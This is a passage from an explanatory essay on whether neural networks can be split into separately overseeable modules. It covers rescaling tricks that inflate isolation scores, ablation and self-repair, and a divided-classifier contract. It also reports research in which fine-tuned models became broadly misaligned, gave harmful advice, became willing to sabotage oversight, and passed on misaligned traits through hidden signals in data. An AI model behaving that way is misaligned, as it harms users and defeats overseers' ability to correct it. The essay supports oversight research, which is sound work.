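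### Why the size of a weight can mislead

In code, one class either uses another or doesn't. In most networks, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so a list of connections shows very little. Researchers therefore treat larger weights as stronger dependencies.

For example, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, define the isolation of a module C as:

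I(C) = W<sub>int</sub> / (W<sub>int</sub> + W<sub>ext</sub>)

W<sub>int</sub> is the total absolute weight of the connections inside the module, and W<sub>ext</sub> is the total for those that cross its boundary. A partition's isolation is the average isolation of its modules. This measure is very close to TurboMQ, which counts crossing connections at half their weight and sums over the modules instead of averaging.

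Suppose a ReLU neuron has one input and one output, both with weight 1. If the input is 3, the neuron's activity is 3, and it adds 3 to the next neuron's input. A module containing the neuron and its input has one connection inside and one crossing the boundary, so its isolation is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5.

If we multiply the input weight by 10 and the output weight by 1/10, the neuron's activity rises to 30 for the same input, but it still adds 3 to the next neuron. The network's outputs don't change, yet the module's isolation rises to 10/(10 + 0.1), or 0.99. Scaling the other way would lower it to 0.01.

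Any ReLU neuron allows this, as long as its bias (a constant added to its input) is scaled along with its input weights. Many recent language models use gated neurons, which multiply two quantities together, and one of those quantities can be scaled in the same way. Attention allows even more freedom. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out that two of the matrices in an attention head affect the output only through their product, so many pairs of matrices give the same head.

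A score based on raw weights may still be informative, because there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would unbalance neurons in a way that raises the score of a particular partition. The score is much less trustworthy once somebody has a reason to improve it. If a regulator required an isolation of 0.9, a developer could often get closer to it by rescaling neurons, without retraining the model or changing any of its answers.

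When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be more clusterable, they realized that training would improve the score through this rescaling, without making the network more modular "in any real sense". They therefore rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step, giving its input weights and bias a combined length of √2 and adjusting its output weights to compensate. In the example above, this gives both versions of the module an isolation of 0.67. That number is still partly a convention, because a length of 1 would have given 0.5.

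They made this correction only for that experiment. Their main results use raw absolute weights, except for an adjustment for batch normalization, a step in some networks that standardizes activity. That adjustment doesn't remove the freedom to rescale. Soligo and colleagues' isolation formula also uses raw weights.

Other measures avoid the problem by combining quantities from both sides of a neuron. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper about pruning, discusses how to rank neurons by importance. Multiplying the variance of a neuron's activity by the squared length of its output weights works better than using the variance alone, which fails because rescaling can put the neurons in almost any order. In the example, the variance goes up by a factor of 100 and the squared length goes down by the same factor, so the product stays the same.

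One can also multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output, which gives a product that rescaling does not change. In the example, the product is 1 both before rescaling (1 × 1) and after it (10 × 0.1). *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) describes whole networks by their paths for this reason. But path products show which inputs can affect which outputs, while a score for a boundary must measure how much one hidden part depends on another.

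### Active together, or dependent on each other

Each call in Mono2Micro's traces is a real dependency, whereas a recording of neurons shows only which ones were active. Suppose one neuron detects French text and another in the same layer detects accented letters. They are usually active together, but neither can affect the other while the network processes a given token, because both take the same vector as input at the same time.

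A neuron can also depend on another without the two being active together. If one neuron suppresses another, the second is silent whenever the first is active, even though it depends strongly on the first. Some methods treat negative correlations as signs of a relationship, but a correlation still doesn't show which neuron affects the other, or whether a third drives both.

The way to find out is to change one part and see what happens. Soligo and colleagues did this with small networks trained to move around a grid. During training, they gave each neuron a position and penalized long connections, which encouraged separate modules to form. They then disabled one module at a time by setting all its parameters to −50.

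In a three-dimensional grid, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a flat grid where the network had to reach a key, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. A network trained with a weaker penalty had less distinct modules. Disabling one reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling another reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

These results are far more convincing than an isolation score, because rescaling the original network couldn't have produced them. But while disabling a module reduced the success rate in the three-dimensional grid by an average of 36%, reversing the signs of its parameters reduced it by an average of 73%. A reversed module pushes the network the wrong way instead of merely ceasing to contribute. An overseer who wants to know what happens without a module should therefore disable it rather than alter it in some other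 way.

Removing modules can still fail to reveal a dependency. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* warns that such experiments don't properly capture cases where each of several causes is enough to produce the same effect. If a shop can switch instantly between two payment processors, turning off either one changes nothing, so a tester might conclude that the shop needs neither. Testing pairs would reveal this mistake, but other backups may involve three or more parts. A network divided into 20 modules has 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations of modules.

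### Grouping by inputs and grouping by outputs

Grouping similar neurons requires a definition of "similar". Two neurons might be similar because they respond to the same inputs or because they affect the network's answers in the same way. Likewise, a programmer could group a shop's code by when it runs, such as at checkout, or by what it changes, such as an invoice.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, studied 249 small networks that recognized handwritten digits. They clustered the neurons in each 64-neuron layer separately with eight measures of similarity, four based on inputs and four on outputs. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar clusters, but clusters based on inputs had little in common with those based on outputs. This disagreement was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

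Digit recognition may not divide into natural modules at all, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge, so the two kinds of cluster might agree better on a task that does. But the distinction matters for language models. Yu and colleagues clustered neurons in Qwen2.5 by which requests activated them, which is an input-based method. A virology module found this way might consist mostly of neurons that recognize the subject and leave out many of the neurons that produce the answer, which are the ones an overseer needs for an off switch.

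Lange and colleagues also cast doubt on one of the more encouraging results about clustering, Filan and colleagues' finding that dropout made their networks more clusterable. In Lange and colleagues' experiments, dropout raised the modularity score more than any other technique they tried, although they had expected it to make networks less modular by spreading each function over many neurons. It raised the score by turning neurons into near-copies of each other, presumably so that the network still works when some of them are off. They suggest that this may also explain Filan and colleagues' result.

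If so, a higher score sometimes reflects redundancy rather than a division of labor. Redundancy also makes ablation less informative, because the near-copies act as backups that hide dependencies.

### What a score has to beat

A good score means little unless it is compared with the score of a network without meaningful modules. Filan and colleagues made this comparison by shuffling the weights of their trained networks. In a VGG image classifier trained with pruning and an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights toward zero, 39% of a typical cluster's connection weight went to other clusters. After shuffling, only 6% did, so the trained network was much less clusterable than chance. Their MLP trained with dropout and pruning had a worse score, 70%, but it was more clusterable than chance because its shuffled copies had 77%.

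The comparison also depends on what the shuffle preserves. After pruning, most weights are zero, and an ordinary shuffle moves the zeros too. Filan and colleagues also tried a stricter shuffle that kept the zeros in place and moved only the remaining weights. The strictly shuffled networks were more clusterable than the ordinarily shuffled ones, so some of the structure lay in which connections had survived pruning. The trained networks were still more clusterable than both.

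A score that beats its baseline may show only that the network has learned something. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on images of random noise with random labels. When there were too many images to memorize, about 78% of the connection weight left a cluster, the same as in shuffled copies of the networks. When there were few enough to memorize, the share was 73%, compared with 76% after shuffling. Networks that had learned to read digits had similar shares, 74% before shuffling and 77% after. Memorizing noise therefore produced about as much clustering as learning a real task, and it's hard to see what useful modules a network that memorizes noise would have.

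A baseline with shuffled weights shows whether the arrangement of the weights matters, and an untrained baseline shows whether training made a difference. To find out whether a particular module is special, the right comparison is with random groups of neurons of the same size, as in Hod and colleagues' ablation tests.

### Tests on networks with known structure

Network scientists usually measure modularity with a score called Q. Q is the share of connections that fall inside modules, minus the baseline share expected if connections were random but every node kept the same number of them. For the two triangles joined by one edge, six of the seven edges are inside a triangle, or 86%. The expected share is 50%, so Q is about 0.36. The maximum for two equal modules is 0.5.

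A network can have nearly the same score with almost no division of labor. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks from two groups of 100 neurons and gave each group a different handwritten digit as input. The network had to return the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. Each group could therefore specialize in its own digit and pass on to the other group only whether that digit was odd or even.

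The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that actually existed. For this design, Q has a simple formula:

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

They also measured specialization in three ways. First, they squeezed each group's output through five neurons and retrained only the final step, to see whether the group named its own digit better than the other group's digit. Second, they looked for the 5% of the network's weights that were best at recognizing a digit and checked which group those weights were in. Third, they tested how far a group's activity depended on its own digit.

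At a Q of 0.35, where about 18% of the possible connections between the groups exist, the groups had little or no specialization by any of the three measures. Two of the measures began to rise only when Q was above 0.49, with fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. Q is of some use, because more structural modularity did lead to more specialization, but any threshold would have to be very close to the maximum, at least for networks like these.

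Q can also miss obvious modules. Its baseline allows any node to connect to any other, but neurons in an ordinary layered network connect only to adjacent layers. A module that runs through several layers therefore has fewer internal connections than the baseline predicts. Soligo and colleagues found that the standard algorithm for maximizing Q split such modules. It also grouped inputs with the many neurons they fed, even when those neurons belonged to different modules.

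The solution was to leave out the input layer at first and then merge neighboring modules whenever this improved the total of two measures, isolation and agreement with clusters based on activity. Merging raised average isolation by 17% and agreement by 34%, which is unsurprising because the method is designed to increase them. The experiments with disabled modules are much better evidence that the method found real parts.

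The most direct test is to train a network on a task with a known structure and check whether a method recovers that structure. In *Neural Sculpting* (2023), Patil, Michael and Dovrolis began with a task that has four inputs and four outputs. Two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the other two only on the last two inputs. A network could solve this task with two separate halves.

One study trained nine networks to perfect accuracy on a task with two independent halves, then compared the path products between related inputs and outputs with those between unrelated ones. In the three networks with one hidden layer, the unrelated paths were significantly weaker. In the six deeper networks, the test didn't detect the separation. So training can solve such a task perfectly without leaving two recognizable halves in the weights.

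Patil and colleagues' remedy was to prune the networks before looking for modules. They removed as many neurons as possible without losing accuracy, then as many connections as possible. This worked well on several tasks. When networks had to identify two handwritten digits side by side, the method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials.

They also had to fix a flaw in their modularity score, which couldn't detect when all the neurons in a layer belonged together or when each belonged in its own module. They added a test that compares which later neurons two neurons can reach. If there are 20 later neurons and the two reach 10 and 8 of them, they would be expected to share 10 × 8 / 20 = 4 by chance. If they share fewer than 4, the test classifies them as separable.

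Even with these fixes, the method was less successful when two functions shared more of their inputs. On a harder task with digits, it usually found the parts that produced the outputs but often put all the neurons in the middle layers into one module. When a network had fewer layers than the task had levels, the method also merged functions that it kept separate in deeper networks. These networks were small and heavily pruned, and subjects in a language model probably share far more than two digits do.

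### Use cases, purity, balance and co-change

A set of prompts is a natural substitute for a use case, though like Mono2Micro's recordings, it can leave a lot out. A Java class either runs in a use case or doesn't, but an ordinary network computes a value for every neuron on every token, so somebody has to decide how active a neuron must be to count as having run. This is easier with a mixture of experts, because the router's choices show exactly which experts ran.

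The same difficulty affects purity. With equal weight for every subject, a module that is slightly active on all of them would get the worst possible score. The obvious repair is to weight subjects by activity:

purity = −Σ<sub>s</sub> p<sub>s</sub> ln p<sub>s</sub>

p<sub>s</sub> is the share of the module's activity that comes from prompts on subject s. If 70% comes from virology, 20% from medicine and 10% from cooking, the score is 0.80, equivalent to about 2.2 equally active subjects. Counting the three subjects equally would give a score of 1.10.

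A low score would show that the module does little besides virology, but not that it contains most of the model's virology knowledge. The second property matters more for an off switch, and checking it requires removing the module and testing what the model can still do. GRAM's compute ratio, calculated with a module off, is such a test.

Balance is the easiest measure to transfer because it only requires counting neurons. Lange and colleagues also use entropy here, to calculate an effective number of clusters. For 64 neurons, that number is 2 if they form two equal clusters but only 1.08 if 63 are in one cluster and one is alone. This check would have caught Filan and colleagues' misleading near-zero n-cuts. But equal sizes aren't a sensible goal. A model may contain far less knowledge of virology than of everyday English, and GRAM's modules worked well with missing labels only when the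 modules were very small.

Co-change has been harder to carry over so far. MEM can link classes that developers edit together, but fine-tuning usually changes every weight that isn't frozen. A co-change measure for networks would have to compare how much each weight changed, which again depends on scale. In the rescaled neuron above, the input weight is ten times as large and its gradient is a tenth as large, so one step of plain gradient descent changes that weight by a hundredth as much relative to its size. Two networks that give identical answers can therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

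Measuring behavior is more promising. An overseer could fine-tune a model on one subject and test whether its answers on others change. Sometimes they change a lot, as in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly much more broadly. But such a test can only show that two behaviors are linked. It can't identify which parts of the network link them.

### What could replace an interface count

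A part of a network has no declared list of ways to call it, and counting the connections that cross its boundary isn't a good substitute. In Béna and Goodman's task, for example, each group needs to send only one bit (odd or even), but at a Q of 0.35 about 1,760 connections run in each direction.

One possible replacement is the dimension of the signal a module sends, meaning the number of independent directions in which it varies. GRAM's virology module adds 1,600 numbers in each layer, but if they always rose and fell together in fixed proportions, the module would in effect send only one number. Researchers could measure the dimension by recording these numbers over many texts.

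Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues propose a related idea based on the many ways to change a network's weights without changing its behavior, such as rescaling a neuron. If two modules don't interact, such a change in one never interferes with such a change in the other. If the first module passes variables to the second, only changes that leave all those variables unchanged are guaranteed not to interfere. Each additional variable adds a constraint, so the number of independent variables is a kind of interface count.

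Bushnaq and colleagues use this to argue that training may favor boundaries after all. According to singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn, training is biased toward solutions whose weights can vary more freely. Other things being equal, weights have more of this freedom when modules pass few variables to each other. Bushnaq and colleagues call the argument heuristic and say it could fail if real networks have no good modular solutions. The modest clustering in trained image networks suggests that any such bias is weak, though clustering by raw weights may be a poor way to detect it.

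A dimension count has two weaknesses. First, activity in a real network never lies exactly in a few directions, so someone has to decide how much variation to ignore, and a cutoff based on raw size would bring back the problem of scale. Second, an interface with few dimensions can still carry a lot of information. In the earlier example of superposition, two numbers were enough to represent five subjects.

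The other candidate measure of coupling is how much worse the network's predictions get when everything one part sends to another is replaced by zero or by its average value. Rescaling neurons doesn't affect the result, because it leaves the effects of these signals unchanged. Researchers already switch off whole modules this way, but using the loss from cutting a single boundary between parts as a standard coupling score is still only a proposal.

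This would measure how much the receiver relies on the messages, not how complicated they are. In Béna and Goodman's task, losing the one bit would seriously hurt performance because neither group could reliably return the correct digit. That boundary would score badly on loss but very well on dimension. The reverse could happen if a part sends a lot of information that the receiver could get elsewhere. An overseer would therefore want both measures.

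These measures would be convenient to try on GRAM. Its developers have already measured the damage from switching modules off, and counting the directions the virology module uses would require only recordings of its output.

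## Whether overseeing each part tells an overseer about the whole

Even if measurements showed low coupling between every pair of modules in a model, an overseer would still want to know whether inspecting and testing each module separately shows how the complete model will behave. Programmers rely on a similar inference from a program's parts to the whole every day.

### What a contract lets a reviewer skip

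In software, a contract is a statement of what a part will do when it receives certain requests. The contract for the shop's shipping service might be that, given a list of items, a valid address and an order number, it ships the items once and returns a tracking number. One reviewer can check that the shipping code does this without reading the code for orders. Another can check that the order service works with any shipping service that meets the contract. If both checks succeed, the two services will work together, even though nobody has read both. If the shipping team later rewrites its code, only the first check needs repeating.

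This is called local reasoning. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that local checking, repair and reuse all rely on it and don't transfer naturally to neural networks.

Local reasoning works only under two conditions. First, the contract must cover everything the other parts rely on. The shop in the earlier example shipped the same order twice because the contract didn't cover repeated requests, and the order number fixes that. Second, the part must have no way to affect the others except through its interface. A shipping service that could write to the billing database might meet its contract and still corrupt every invoice.

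Separate models that communicate through a router can meet the second condition, although contracts for them are hard to write. Both conditions fail inside a single network, because every layer writes to the same residual stream and nobody has written down what the later layers rely on.

### A contract for a divided classifier

Lee and colleagues propose a contract for a classifier split into one component per class. The contract compares the recombined components with the original network.

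The comparison concentrates on the decision boundary, the inputs for which a tiny change would switch the answer from one class to another. Two classifiers can be equally accurate on a standard test and still differ on many of these borderline inputs, because a test covers the possible inputs so sparsely. The contract has three conditions:

- Near the boundary, the recombined components give a different answer from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
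- No two components overlap by more than γ. Overlap is the Jaccard index of the units (such as neurons) that they use, which Qi and colleagues called coupling.
- Every component leaves out at least a share η of the original's units.

Lee and colleagues set ε at 10%, γ at 50% and η at 30%. Without the last two conditions, 14 complete copies of a network would count as a division into 14 parts.

Nobody can list all the borderline inputs, so the paper treats the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins as the region near the boundary. An input's margin is the gap between its two highest class scores. For example, an article about a brewery that scores 5.1 for "company" and 4.9 for "building" has a margin of 0.2.

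Their method, SAVED, has four steps:

1. It makes a copy of the network for each class. Each copy compares the score for its own class with the best score for any other.
2. It searches for inputs on which a division is likely to fail. Starting from a real input, it makes small changes that push the network toward a different answer until the answer flips. The changed input may be well past the boundary, so SAVED takes the midpoint between it and the original, keeps the half whose two ends still get different answers, and repeats. Ten repetitions shrink the gap by a factor of about a thousand.
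3. It uses these inputs, along with ordinary ones, to learn which units each copy can do without. The weights themselves stay fixed.
4. It recombines the components and checks the three conditions.

For language, Lee and colleagues used BERT-small, a small transformer that processes text but doesn't generate it. The two tasks were to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 types (DBPedia-14) and news articles into four topics (AG News). They also tried two existing pruning methods, Wanda and MI pruning, on DBPedia-14.

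| Method and task | Different answers near the boundary (limit 10%) | Largest overlap (limit 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAVED, encyclopedia entries | 5.2% | 36% |
| SAVED, news articles | 21.3% | 40% |
| Wanda, removing single weights, encyclopedia entries | 1.0% | 99% |
| Wanda, removing whole neurons, encyclopedia entries | 38.0% | 99% |
| MI pruning, removing whole neurons, encyclopedia entries | 34.9% | 87% |

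Only the first row meets the contract. Its figure of 5.2% rises to 6.4% after allowing for sampling error, which is still within the limit. Wanda reproduced the original model's answers best when it removed individual weights, but only by giving all 14 classes nearly the same network.

The image models, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, both failed on a ten-class set of small photos. Lee and colleagues give only pass or fail marks, but report that any change that brought the answers closer to the original's also increased the overlap. They conclude that language models divide more easily than vision models. This may be true, but the evidence is one success in two language tasks, both with the same small model.

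Even the successful division doesn't allow local reasoning, because the contract covers only the recombined components. The component for the worst of the 14 classes differed from the original on 51% of its borderline inputs, but the division still passed because the other components compensated. A reviewer who tested that component alone would have rejected it. The contract also doesn't guarantee that components that pass separate tests will work together.

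One reason to want such a contract is formal verification, a mathematical proof that, for example, no small change to an input can alter the answer. Lee and colleagues write in their introduction that dividing a network makes verification significantly more scalable. But they don't measure any gain in speed, and in their conclusion they leave the connection to verification for future work. Fourteen components, each half the size of the original, make seven times as much network to check, so dividing would save time only if proofs get much harder as networks grow. They often do, but someone would have to measure whether dividing saves time.

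All of this concerns classifiers. A text generator chooses hundreds of tokens per answer, and each choice affects the next. Suppose the encyclopedia result carried over, with a different choice in 5% of the closest fifth of cases and none elsewhere. The divided model would then choose differently for about 1% of tokens, and the chance of a 500-token answer with no differences would be under 1%. Exact agreement isn't the right standard, though, because many of the differences would be harmless, such as "large" instead of "big". An overseer cares whether an answer helps someone make a weapon, and no single choice between two tokens determines that.

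### Training on one task can change behavior on others

Local reasoning should also mean that changing one part leaves the others working as before. Emergent misalignment is the best-known case where this fails in a language model.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as advising users to electrocute themselves. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the original study found malicious answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected for interesting behavior, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

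In the controls that *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. So insecure code alone wasn't enough, and its context apparently mattered.

It's as if the shop's developers changed how the billing service rounds prices, and the catalog started insulting customers. An overseer who tested every service before the change, but only the billing service afterward, would miss the problem.

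In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law and several other subjects. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, then asked it for ways to make money quickly. Its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Good behavior also spread. Training on about 200 harmless examples reversed the damage from the insecure code.

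The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two became misaligned both times. Misalignment tended to appear late in training, after the model had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model learned. Early stopping is therefore a practical remedy, but the two models most affected both had more than 200 billion weights, which isn't encouraging for frontier models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that the effect may partly reflect quirks of the training data and of how researchers evaluate the answers.

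Which problems an overseer finds also depends on the test. In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues released a benchmark that scores eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed a lot in which behaviors had changed. An overseer who checked only an overall score after each update could therefore miss that a model had become less abusive but more deceptive.

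### Whether anyone can predict where the change will spread

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to personas. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On this account, the model has already learned about such characters from its training text, and fine-tuning makes it act more like one on any subject.

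Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, including some related to deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

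Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They measured how close the model's activations on each test prompt were to its activations on the fine-tuning data, before any fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was to the center of that data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model that was only given an evil system prompt showed no such pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

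If Li and colleagues are right, an overseer could choose which tests to repeat by measuring how close each prompt is to the new training data, much as programmers first retest the code that calls a function they have changed. The predictions are rougher than the correlation of −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. Distance also gives no cutoff beyond which an overseer can safely skip a test. Programmers can get one from the interfaces between services, because a service that never calls billing, directly or through another service, doesn't need retesting when billing changes.

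Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled, since the rival explanations come from experiments with different models, data and training methods.

### Other components can make up for a missing one

Switching off one part can have little effect because another takes over, as with the shop's two payment processors. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that this also happens inside a network. They gave a language model with 7 billion weights factual statements to complete, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than usual. Some late MLPs, which usually lower the score of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score.

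Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads in several families of models. They define self-repair as:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next token when a head is removed, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution to that score. Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Removing a useful head sometimes raised the score.

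Some of this happens without any other component changing what it does. Before the model calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so everything left in it counts for more. If the divisor falls by 2%, a score of 15 for the correct token rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. It makes the effect of each component that writes to the stream depend on all the others, and a log of messages between particular components wouldn't show that.

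McGrath and colleagues also found, more encouragingly for overseers, that switching off one layer noticeably affected only a few later layers, so they describe the layers as fairly loosely coupled. Self-repair is less of a problem when the overseer measures what the model can still do instead of guessing it from how important a part seemed. For example, GRAM's compute ratios already include any compensation by the core on the texts the researchers tested.

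### Whether deception could have a module

GRAM can give virology its own module because somebody can label a paper as virology and direct what the model learns from it into that module. But deception is a tendency in how a model uses what it knows, and it could affect answers about viruses, taxes or chess.

It's hard to say which texts would go into a deception module. Novels, court records and histories of fraud all describe lies, and a model has to understand lying to recognize a scam. Removing that understanding wouldn't be the same as removing a tendency to lie. If Vetter and colleagues are right about the villains, developers would have to remove a lot of fiction to filter out the source.

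Sometimes harmful training data contains nothing a labeler could recognize as harmful. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, though a sensible labeler would have had no reason to send them to a module for deception.

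Some evidence suggests that dispositions are partly localized. Cloud and colleagues put ghost-seeking in its own module, though only in a tiny grid world. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. For each version, they picked the five attention heads, out of 368 candidates, that did most to move the model's activations in a direction associated with misalignment. They then replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's.

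| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three versions. That's a surprisingly small part of the network to affect a disposition so much. But between a quarter and three fifths of the misaligned answers remained. The test also used only nine prompts, and the method requires a copy of the model from before it became misaligned.

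All three of those datasets also consist of advice, which may be why the same heads turned up. Li and colleagues compared the directions in a model's activations associated with misalignment after different kinds of training. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). When they tried to correct the model trained on medical advice by removing the insecure-code direction, it became more misaligned. An overseer might therefore need a different way to turn off misalignment depending on which training caused it.

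A model can also become more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned. This happened when Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, which made it more willing to sabotage oversight as well. A module for general misalignment might therefore leave out the disposition an overseer most wants to control.

### How many versions there are to test

Each optional module doubles the number of versions of a model, because every earlier version can run with the new module on or off. A model with n modules therefore has 2<sup>n</sup> versions, which is 16 for four modules and 1,048,576 for twenty. If testing one version takes an hour, testing every version takes 16 hours with four modules and about 120 years with twenty.

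Software engineers can test services separately if each one meets its contract whatever the others do. For 20 such services, 20 sets of tests are enough. The same would be true of a network if its modules didn't affect each other.

GRAM provides some evidence that modules needn't affect each other much. Turning on the other three modules alongside the virology module didn't hurt the model's performance on virology, even though, with fully labeled data, no training step had used all four together. Roland and colleagues also found that switching off a module hurt predictions mostly on a small number of tokens specific to its subject. On the children's stories, they increased the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20 without adding training data. The model stayed close to normal on the topics it kept, but the separation became slightly weaker because the model also did modestly better on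 topics that were supposed to be off.

This is encouraging, but good predictions on each subject don't show what a model can do when it combines two. Protecting a virus laboratory's computers, for instance, takes some knowledge of both virology and cybersecurity. A version with both modules might be much better at this than either module's test results suggest, and the same goes for combinations that could be used for harm.

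An overseer could compromise by testing the version with every module off, the 20 versions with one module on, and the 190 with two. That's 211 tests, or about nine days at an hour each. They would cover every pair of subjects, but would miss a problem that appears only when three modules are on.

### Restricting access without understanding the whole

Developers who only want to restrict access can reply that they don't need local reasoning. A shop can take away a cashier's authority to give refunds without understanding how the cashier thinks. Roland and colleagues appeal to the same idea, the computer security principle of least privilege, under which nobody should have more permissions than a task requires. To keep a model's virology abilities from the general public, a company has to show that the public version lacks them and that modest retraining doesn't restore them, but it doesn't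 have to explain how the rest of the network works.

This reply also makes the testing manageable. A company with 20 modules and five kinds of customer has to test five of the roughly one million possible versions, because the others matter only if somebody can switch them on.

Emergent misalignment is one reason to give virologists access by switching on a module, rather than by training a model to refuse questions about viruses and then undoing that training for them. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that making a model unlearn its refusals in one narrow area can cause misalignment in others. Switching on an existing module doesn't change any weights.

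The reply is persuasive for subjects that separate cleanly, but less so for those that overlap, like vaccines and weapons. It also assumes that switching off a module removes only abilities, but further training might store some of a model's caution about viruses in the virology module.

Access control also doesn't address a model's dispositions. A model with all its optional modules off could still mislead a customer about a tax bill. To find out whether it would, an overseer would have to test the whole version that the customer uses, and test it again whenever the company fine-tunes it, even if the new training data has nothing to do with tax.
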